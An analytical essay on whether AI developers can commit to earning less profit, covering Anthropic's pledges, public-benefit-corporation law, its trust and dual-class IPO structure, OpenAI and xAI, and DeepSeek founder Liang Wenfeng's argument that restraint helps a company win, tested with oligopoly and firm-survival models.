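Anthropic has no cap like OpenAI's, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He wrote that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to matching those donations.

Apart from the matching, these pledges cost outside investors nothing, so they are much easier to combine with fundraising than a cap is. They also cover much less of the company. If the founders together owned a tenth of Anthropic, their pledge would apply to 8% of its value, compared with the 26% of OpenAI that the Foundation holds. But the founders' promise applies at any level of wealth, so it doesn't depend on an extraordinary profit.

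A pledge is usually harder to enforce than a cap. Donors can often delay or change their minds until they transfer their shares. Moving the shares irrevocably into a charitable fund solves this problem, but donors still choose the causes. A pledge also does little to weaken the incentive to earn. A founder who gives away 80% keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar and directs the other 80 cents to causes they care about, so an altruistic founder may want profit as much as a selfish one.

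Taxes and public funds would leave less to companies' discretion than pledges do, because they would also bind developers that had promised nothing, and a company couldn't drop them to please its next investors. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that the United States tax every company above a certain size at 2.5% of its market value each year, payable in shares, and distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. If a fund kept the shares instead, it would own about 26% of each company after twelve years, the same proportion that the OpenAI Foundation holds in OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 list of possible policies for AI's economic effects also included national wealth funds with stakes in AI and taxes on computing or tokens.

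## Charters that let a company earn less

Unlike pledges and taxes, which apply to money a company has already made, a charter can affect how much the company tries to make. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form the state created in 2013.

### What Delaware law requires

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, states the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

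The law doesn't specify how much weight each of these interests should get. Suppose a PBC can earn $10 billion by releasing a model now or $7 billion by testing it for another three months first. Either choice could be lawful. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Owning shares doesn't usually count as a conflict.

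Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Customers and people harmed by a model can't, because the directors owe them no duty under the public-benefit rules. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $2 trillion, 2% is $40 billion, so listing cuts the requirement by a factor of 20,000. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Either a rich person worried about safety or a hedge fund that wanted higher profits could meet that threshold.

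Winning damages from directors is harder. Since 2020, a director who fails to balance competing interests properly but has no conflict of interest is not treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally, unless the charter provides otherwise. Standard charter terms therefore protect most directors from paying damages.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board can choose its own measures, and the law doesn't require it to publish the report or hire an outside assessor. A PBC can become a conventional corporation fairly easily. The law originally required a two-thirds shareholder vote, but since 2020 a majority has been enough once the board has proposed the change, unless the charter requires more.

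### The sale of Twitter

Directors of an ordinary corporation can also hold prices down or give money away, as long as they can plausibly argue that shareholders will eventually benefit, and courts rarely second-guess them. PBC status matters most when directors can't make that argument.

The two controlling shareholders of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, wanted to keep it mostly free as a community service. They adopted a defence to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from gaining more influence. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck it down, reasoning that directors of a for-profit corporation couldn't use such a defence to protect a strategy that openly rejected maximising the company's value for shareholders.

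Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation when Elon Musk offered about $44 billion for it in April 2022. His price of $54.20 a share was 38% above the closing price on 1 April. The board adopted a measure that would have made it very costly for him to buy more than 15% of the company without its approval, then accepted his offer ten days later. When Musk tried to back out that summer, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

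In an Associated Press story by Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter's sale to Elon Musk to explain public benefit corporations (PBCs). He says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by rejecting an offer so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. That goes slightly too far, because Delaware directors can refuse a high bid if they honestly believe the company is worth more under its own long-term plan. But Twitter's directors couldn't safely have turned down a price they considered excellent on the grounds that Musk would be bad for public debate.

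If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors could have cited its role in public debate as a reason to refuse Musk's offer. They could also have sold to him anyway, and if they had refused, shareholders could have replaced them with people who would accept. PBC status would have protected that role only if the directors had wanted to refuse and shareholders couldn't easily have removed them.

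### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it wanted a structure that could commit it to safety while still earning profits for investors, the trust's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's power to choose directors was meant to grow until it could choose a majority of the board.

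The 2026 listing added two special classes of shares, F for the founders and E for other employees. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the prospectus describe all the share classes.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
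| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will hold about 2% of the economic value but still control 50.1% of the general vote. The prospectus justifies this by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

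The trust's majority on the board depends partly on the founders. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, while shareholders, and so in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve that person's appointment or removal. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single person or group holds most of the votes, and Anthropic qualifies.

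Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a product launch that the founders supported. They could replace the three directors they elect but would need a fourth vote, and the founders could block any change in the seventh seat. The founders couldn't fill that seat alone either, so its current holder could have the deciding vote.

The trust seems to have lost some power in the listing. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter then in force let the trust elect four of the seven directors, although one of those seats was empty. The chief executive broke ties, so the vacancy favoured the founders. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board only that April.

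### How the trust can be overruled

When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that this could defeat the purpose of a body meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives. Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how many votes a change would need.

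The employees' shares now form part of that check. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes them as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

This formalizes a power that employees may have anyway, as OpenAI's staff showed when they backed Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most shareholders do, but many also own stock, so they are not neutral about decisions that would lower its price.

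The founders' control has limits as well. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

He thinks the trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The four in place when Anthropic filed its prospectus were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they don't manage it day to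 day or set its strategy.

### Revenue that Anthropic says it gave up

Anthropic tends to present its mission and its profits as compatible. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC' to promote public good*, the prospectus lists a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" as one of the company's advantages. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), in which Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, says the company's safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits have commercial value as well as public benefit. If so, much of that work is not profit restraint. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the prospectus how much it would pay for safety, so that it sounds like a normal company.

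Turning away customers is a clearer sacrifice. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies. Dario Amodei later said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the amount was $300 million, that was about 6% of the $5 billion a year Anthropic was then taking in. The same amount would have been less than two days' revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

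The lost profit was probably smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic saved the cost of serving those customers and could use the chips to serve others. The ban may also have made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's outputs.

The dispute with the Pentagon could cost Anthropic more. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about one day's revenue in late 2026. But other customers may also stay away, and Anthropic warns investors of this in its prospectus, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors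 include human extinction*.

A district court largely sided with Anthropic in its challenge to the designation in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Its lost government sales count as restraint only if it expected the refusal to cost more than it brought in. It may have expected to lose one contract and gain a reputation for keeping its word, and not foreseen such a severe response.

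Anthropic has also delayed or restricted models. In 2022 it used an early version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and in 2026 it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The cost of such decisions is hard to estimate, because Anthropic could sell its other models in the meantime and announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release also advertises how capable it is.

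Claude carries no advertising, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that this would continue. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT the same month. Both companies are public benefit corporations, and the law allows either choice. Anthropic probably gave up less income by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would have, because it depends more on business customers and has fewer people using its chatbot for free.

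### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in a record IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

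Investors who paid those prices will want profits to grow, but they can't vote the directors out, because the founders can outvote all the public shareholders combined. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus, which says public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

Public shareholders can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and the investment bank Needham had already set a price target of $150. A falling share price would make employees poorer and rivals' job offers more attractive. Anthropic would then have to issue more shares to raise the same amount or to pay its staff as much as before. Whatever its charter said about humanity, shareholders could also sue under federal law if they thought the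 company had misled them about its business.

Anthropic's suppliers may limit its freedom more than its shareholders do. Rijo puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Even if its directors can ignore impatient shareholders, the company still has to pay for the chips it has ordered, so delaying a model could become much harder to afford.

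Gadinis expects public companies to reveal more about their safety work, which would benefit outsiders too, partly because securities law requires disclosure and partly because investors will ask questions. Disclosure would also help shareholders who wanted to challenge how directors balanced profit against other goals, since they can hardly sue over a decision they don't know about.

Founder control doesn't seem to have hurt investors in other technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, among technology companies listed since 1980, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control. But investors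 could reasonably buy Anthropic's shares without expecting its founders to give up much profit.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's restrictions are stricter on paper than Anthropic's. OpenAI's foundation chooses and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC through its Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares). Those directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters, but must balance those interests against the mission on other matters, such as prices and advertising. Anthropic's directors have a PBC duty to balance the two even when safety is at stake.

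The people applying OpenAI's rules are less independent than Anthropic's trustees. At the restructuring, the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its company overlapped almost entirely, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The foundation's 26% stake in the company also gave it a reason to favour profit, and Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. However, two attorneys general oversee OpenAI because it began as a charity. Anthropic didn't, so if its directors and trustees agreed to neglect the mission, probably only its shareholders could challenge them for it.

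A controlling owner can usually remove a company's public-benefit duty, so the legal status can mean little by itself. Musk's AI company, xAI, began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public mission.

This would be harder for Anthropic's founders because Delaware requires the board to propose a charter change before shareholders vote on it. The founders would need the support of a fourth director as well as their own 50.1%. The directors chosen by the trust could block the change if the director in the seventh seat sided with them.

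### Directors as judges of their own balancing

A director who wants to maximise profit can usually justify it as a public benefit. If humanity is safer with a responsible company in the lead, and staying in the lead takes money, then almost any profitable decision serves the mission. Directors may sincerely believe this. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley can become so convinced they are doing good that they don't ask how to measure it. She thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive, and wonders whether competition from less cautious Chinese models will lead American developers to loosen their safeguards.

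More than 30 American states let directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and communities when deciding whether to sell. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms under such laws. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders and often for executives, but very rarely won limits on how the buyer could later treat anyone else. PBC law requires directors to consider other people, while these laws only permit it, so a PBC might do somewhat better. But so few people can enforce the duty that it seems unlikely to change behaviour much.

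There is less research on companies with public-benefit status. J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had published the reports their states required. Most were small and new, so some may not have known about the rule. Lawsuits over directors' duty to balance profit with other interests have been extremely rare, and no reported Delaware decision seems to have held a PBC's directors liable for striking the wrong balance.

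Investors don't appear to be very worried either. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that ordinary venture capital firms were putting substantial amounts into public benefit corporations (PBCs). The firms may have thought that a public mission would attract customers and staff, or they may have expected the legal status to make no difference to how the companies behaved.

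The publicly traded PBCs that Ortutay names, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. Their directors also rarely have to choose between a large profit and protecting the public from risks on the scale that AI companies describe, so their record is weak evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI would do.

The best reply to the critics is that a charter can only help directors who are already willing to accept less profit. They need a legal reason to do so and enough security to keep their jobs afterwards. Anthropic's directors have both as long as the founders and the trust agree. Such protection is most useful for decisions that cost a lot immediately and may never benefit shareholders, such as withholding a very profitable model for a year. None of the sacrifices Anthropic has put a figure on comes close to that, and an ordinary company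 could probably have defended each of them as good for its reputation.

If the founders and the trustees disagreed about such a decision, the charter would help much less. In a podcast with Frazier (2026), *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Tallarita discussed what would make safety commitments last when they conflict with profit. Letting the trust fill the seventh board seat without the founders' consent would help at Anthropic. The trustees could then insist on a costly delay even if the founders had changed their minds, though enough staff would still have to stay and carry it out.

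## Does the company that takes less win?

A charter can protect directors who accept lower profits, but it can't make their company succeed. Liang Wenfeng thinks restraint itself does that. In the leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, he returns to the idea many times without ever setting it out in order. His argument amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may eventually account for a tenth of GDP, so a small share is enough for any company.
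2. A company that tries to take most of the gains will meet resistance.
3. A rival content with less will beat a company that wants more.
4. Restraint keeps a team of researchers together.
5. Restraint therefore raises a company's chance of building AGI.

Winning here means building AGI. A company could do that without earning the most money, or earn the most money without doing it.

### A small share of a very large market

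World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a tenth of it would be $12 trillion. *梁文锋的目标，好单一* (版面之外, 2026) recounts how Liang imagines a company that wants 5% of world output losing to one that wants 1%, which then loses to one that wants 0.1%. Even 0.1% would be $120 billion a year, 120 times the revenue he thinks DeepSeek needs to cover all its costs.

AI could do work worth a tenth of GDP while its developers collect far less. If a model does $40 of work for $4 worth of tokens, the customer keeps 90% of the benefit. At that ratio, developers would share $1.2 trillion instead of $12 trillion. This is more likely if Liang is right that competition will rule out windfall profits. But a 1% share would still be $12 billion, plenty for a company of DeepSeek's present size.

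So a small share is probably worth having, but that doesn't mean a company is more likely to get one by aiming for less. If a company has a 10% chance of taking 5% of the market, one that aims for 1% needs a 50% chance of success to have the same expected share. An owner who cares only about building AGI, as Liang says he does, can aim lower in return for a much smaller improvement in the odds.

### Resistance to whoever takes most

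Liang told investors that OpenAI had believed from the start that it could monopolise the world. But in an interview summarised by Longport, Sam Altman said he didn't expect a winner-takes-all market, because OpenAI had many large, well-funded competitors.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also sees room for several companies, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. He thinks one company is more likely to take the whole market once the technology settles and innovation slows. If he is right, no company can take most of the gains yet, however much profit it seeks, and DeepSeek's success so far is little evidence of how a dominant company would fare.

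Large profits attract opposition, as regulators investigate dominant companies and customers look for a second supplier. But low prices attract opposition too. Liang concedes in the transcript on 虎嗅网 that competitors certainly don't cheer when DeepSeek cuts its prices. The House committees want fewer Chinese models in American companies, even though DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown enormously despite plenty of resistance.

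版面之外 suggests that a low ceiling on profit also reduces the number of competitors, because rivals give up when the business no longer makes financial sense. Some have given up. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes a recruiter who says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Liang expects three or four serious competitors to remain in China, according to The Low Down. But the cost of training would have driven some companies out whatever DeepSeek charged.

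### When products are identical, and when they aren't

Liang's claim looks strongest under Bertrand competition, where sellers of identical products lose all their customers if they charge more than a rival. He accepts that the process has a limit, since a company that takes too little can't survive.

How low a company can set its price depends on its costs, which are unrelated to how much profit it wants. Suppose a greedy company can serve a million tokens for 20 cents, while a modest one needs 25 cents and wants only 5% on top. The modest company must charge 26.25 cents. The greedy one can charge 26, take all the customers and earn 30% over its cost. If their costs were equal, the greedy company would match the modest one's price rather than lose every sale.

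Accepting a lower return matters more when a company decides whether to pay for its next model. If the expected return is 12% a year, owners who would accept 10% will go ahead and owners who insist on 20% won't. After several generations of models, the owners who accept lower returns may be the only ones left. This version of Liang's claim is more defensible, but it concerns only the return owners require. Owners who require little could still charge customers as much as possible.

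The technology blog kuber.studio argues that the company that takes less wins only in a commodity market where customers can switch very easily. Its counterexample is Apple, which has kept very high margins for two decades because people are used to the iPhone and everything that works with it.

Business customers face similar obstacles. A bank that uses 10 billion tokens a month would save $10,000 a month by moving to a model that costs $1 less per million. If testing the new model and rewriting the bank's software cost $300,000, the bank would need 30 months to recover the expense. Both models would be obsolete long before then, so the bank's current supplier can charge more without losing its business.

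ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, but kept them because users were so loyal. If people stay out of habit with a developer that hardly tries to keep them, some would probably also stay with one that charged more than its rivals.

Differences in quality weaken price competition further. A developer whose model saves an engineer an extra $5 per task can charge up to $5 more per task and keep the customer. Liang names cost, time and user experience as the only lasting differences between developers, but time alone can be worth a lot, because a developer that is six months ahead spends those months selling something nobody else has.

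A cheap seller also needs enough chips to serve the customers it attracts. If buyers want 100 units and the cheap seller can supply only 10, a more expensive rival can sell the other 90. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which arrived recently. Even if that figure is very inaccurate, DeepSeek couldn't take most of OpenAI's customers, however low its prices.

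DeepSeek's research may make its products harder to replace. Liang most wants to build a model that keeps learning and could spend two months getting to know a company's work, as a new employee does. kuber.studio points out that customers would find such a model very hard to swap for another. Suppose a trained model saves a company $50,000 a month, and a replacement would save only half of that during its two months of learning. Switching would cost the company $50,000 before it paid for any tokens. If DeepSeek succeeds, it will weaken the price competition that Liang's argument depends on.

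### Committing to sell more

A better explanation of how a company could win by caring less about profit is that its rivals then behave differently. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), showed that this effect can increase a company's earnings when its managers pursue something besides profit.

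Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price:

price − cost = 90 − total output

If A expects B to make q units, A's most profitable output is (90 − q) / 2. When both firms maximise profit, each makes 30 units and earns 30 on each, for a profit of 900.

Now suppose A commits to making 45 units. B's best response is to cut its output to 22.5. The margin on each unit falls to 22.5, but A sells enough more that its total profit rises to 1,012.5, while B's falls to 506.25.

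A can't get this result by announcing that it will make 45. If B believed the announcement and made 22.5, A could earn even more by cutting its own output to 33.75. B would see that coming and ignore the announcement. A therefore needs a way to commit to the larger output, which its manager's pay can provide. If A adds a bonus worth 22.5 per unit sold to its manager's profit-based pay, the manager will want to make 45 units. Owners reward output this way in Vickers's model and reward revenue in Fershtman and Judd's.

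B's owners can do the same. When each firm chooses its bonus with the other's in mind, both settle on 18 per unit, and each makes 36 units.

| | A's output | B's output | Margin | A's profit | B's profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Only A commits | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 506.25 | 2,278 |
| Both reward sales | 36 | 36 | 18 | 648 | 648 | 2,592 |

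Rewarding sales can raise a firm's profit if its rival doesn't do the same, but when both firms do it, they lose 504 between them compared with ordinary competition. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, rises by 792. If either firm alone went back to maximising profit, its profit would fall further, to 576.

The result reverses when the firms sell differentiated products and compete on price. Suppose each firm's sales are 60, minus twice its own margin, plus its rival's margin. If both maximise profit, each has a margin of 20, sells 40 units and earns 800. If A commits to a margin of 16, B cuts its own to 19, and profits fall to 752 for A and 722 for B. If A commits to a margin of 22, B raises its own to 20.5, and profits rise to 803 for A and 840.5 for B.

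The two cases differ because B reacts differently. B produces less when A commits to a larger output, but when A commits to a lower price, B cuts its price too, so A gains fewer customers than it hoped. Owners in the price game should therefore tell their managers to care less about sales.

AI has features of both games. Developers order chips well in advance and then sell what those chips can produce. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that choose their capacity first and then compete on price can end up with the same result as in the output game. DeepSeek could try to commit itself by buying chips, and Liang told investors that ideally it would spend the whole funding round on them within six months. But it would gain the advantage in the example only if rivals responded by buying fewer. DeepSeek is probably too small to change their plans, and while chips are scarce,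 someone else will buy any that a rival gives up.

DeepSeek's pricing looks more like the price game. Rivals cut their prices after it released V4, which is the reaction that makes committing to a low price unprofitable. DeepSeek then raised its price in August, so the low price was hardly a commitment. Rivals also can't react to a commitment they don't know about. Liang explained his pricing rule in a private meeting whose host asked the investors not to repeat what they heard, so most competitors could have learned of it only through the leaks.

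### Which companies survive

A company that earns less might still last longer. The usual argument against this is that markets weed out companies that don't maximise profit.

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that nobody can know in advance which plan will earn the most, so the companies that survive are those that take in more than they spend, whether through skill or luck, and others copy them. By that test, a restrained company survives as long as it makes some profit. Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that companies far from maximising their returns would lose resources and could continue only with outside money, so economists could treat the survivors as if they maximised profit.

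Friedman's argument assumes that companies have to live on what they earn, but many leading AI developers, such as Zhipu and Anthropic, don't. For now, investors decide which of them survive, based on their guesses about future profits.

In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), Mark Schaffer challenged the idea that profit-maximisers survive best. He assumed that firms are few enough for each to affect the others' profits, and that the firm with the higher profit survives or gets copied. In the output example, suppose B keeps making 30 units while A raises its output to 45. A's profit falls from 900 to 675, but B's falls further, to 450, so A is now ahead. If firms keep copying whoever is ahead, both end up making 45 units and earning nothing. If one of them then cuts its output to raise its profit, its rival's profit rises even more.

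DeepSeek's price cuts might work like this against other start-ups that depend on selling access to models. If investors back whichever company is doing best, a price cut that costs DeepSeek $100 million and its closest rival $300 million could improve DeepSeek's prospects. The cut would do little harm to Google or Alibaba, which can pay for AI out of their other businesses. A company with many competitors also bears the whole cost of its price cut but gains only a little on each of them.

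In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found another weakness in the argument that profit-maximising companies survive. In their model, a company's earnings vary randomly, and it fails when its cash reserve runs out. Because the owners prefer money now to money later, they do best by withdrawing everything above a certain reserve. A company run this way eventually has a bad enough spell to fail.

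In a simplified version, a company starts with a reserve of three units, which grows by one unit in 60% of years and shrinks by one in the other 40%. If the company pays out everything above three units, it is certain to fail eventually, after about 21 years on average. If it never pays anything out, it has a 70% chance of lasting forever. So if most new companies follow the first policy and a few follow the second, nearly all the old companies will be ones that followed the second, even though it didn't maximise their value to their owners.

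This result supports patience about payouts, but not low prices. AI developers that seek the highest profit generally reinvest their earnings too, so they don't have the weakness Dutta and Radner identified. Low prices also slow the reserve's growth. If near-cost pricing reduced the share of good years from 60% to 55%, the patient company's chance of lasting forever would fall from 70% to 45%.

Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson came closest to Liang's argument in *The Nonprofit Sector and Industry Performance* (2006). They pointed out that an organisation that values its output for its own sake behaves like a profit-maximiser with lower costs. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and the people running a nonprofit would give up $2 to see one more person use it. They will sell at any price above $8, while an ordinary company needs at least $10. If enough nonprofits could afford to do this,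 they would drive the ordinary companies out. For-profit companies remain because donors and founders have limited money to give up.

DeepSeek's situation fits part of this model. Liang seems willing to accept a lower return on his own 20 billion yuan than most investors would. But that is only about $3 billion, roughly a third of 1% of Anthropic's computing commitments, so it can't supply much of the market. An owner can also have this advantage without being generous. Amazon, which has much more money than Liang, can accept a low return on a model that brings customers to its cloud business.

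### Keeping the team together

Liang says DeepSeek's only core interest is the stability of its team. He thinks the company will certainly build AGI if its people stay. He says restraint helps keep them because they are proud of making AI cheap and open. When DeepSeek cut a model's price by three quarters, he said, many of them cheered in the company's group chat.

Restraint also leaves researchers time to think. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek tries to limit assigned projects to half of employees' working time and lets them choose how to spend the rest, if there is enough computing power. Employees rarely work overtime. To make this possible, the company turns down projects outside its main research and leaves many of its products unimproved.

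DeepSeek seems to keep most of its researchers. According to TechNode (2026), its April 2026 report on V4 lists nearly 300 contributors and marks 10 of them, a little over 3%, as having left. That isn't an annual rate, and it leaves out anyone who left before working on V4 or after the report came out. At least five core researchers had left since the second half of 2025. PEdaily's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026) names several, including Luo Fuli, who went to run Xiaomi's AI laboratory, and Guo Daya, who joined ByteDance. Most people who leave DeepSeek join other companies or return to universities, and very few start their own companies.

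ByteDance's main AI research team, Seed, lost nearly 70 specialists in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. Seed is much larger than DeepSeek, so comparing the number of departures makes DeepSeek look better than comparing the rates would. If Seed had 1,500 people, it would have lost fewer than 5% of them.

American figures give some support to the idea that a mission helps. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the data company Zeki in which OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining talent while DeepMind was losing it. Some researchers thought DeepMind's focus on selling Gemini had displaced the long-term science that attracted them, which fits Liang's view. But OpenAI and Anthropic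 are also highly commercial, and staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers.

Researchers will give up some pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish offered roughly 25% less. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) explains that matching people to a mission can save money because someone who already wants the result needs smaller bonuses to do good work.

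A discount of that size wouldn't be enough to keep the most sought-after people. ChinaTechNews puts top annual pay for AI specialists in China at 20 million yuan. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) reports that Guo's package at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan a year, depending on the value of his stock options. Someone who turned that down for 20 million would give up 80% of the offered pay for the sake of the mission.

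DeepSeek evidently didn't expect many people to do that. GMT8 Press reports in *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* that the departures helped persuade it to raise outside money. DeepSeek gave employees options, which Liang told investors had greatly reduced the risk of losing staff. PEdaily reports that DeepSeek's valuation has since passed 500 billion yuan. At that price, a 0.02% stake is worth 100 million yuan, as much as Guo might earn in a year. The options are worth so much because investors expect DeepSeek to make a great deal of money.

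Investors also reportedly agreed not to poach DeepSeek's researchers or fund any companies those researchers started. PEdaily has seen few reports of departures since the first funding round, but the reason could be the options, the restrictions, the mission or a mix of these.

Researchers' ties to China may matter too. A Hoover Institution study of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside the country. Some of them might not want an American job at any salary. DeepSeek is hiring quickly, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). People who join now know that the company is very valuable, so the mission may be a smaller part of why they join.

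Open publication and free time for research probably help DeepSeek keep staff, and both reduce its profit somewhat. The evidence that low prices help is much weaker. Researchers may well have liked the price cut, but nobody has shown that they would have left without it.

### Does restraint raise the chance of AGI?

Even if restraint keeps the team together, it may make computing power harder to get. Liang told the same investors that a lack of it was DeepSeek's main disadvantage against American developers. He said that training a model as large as the Americans' would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which DeepSeek couldn't buy.

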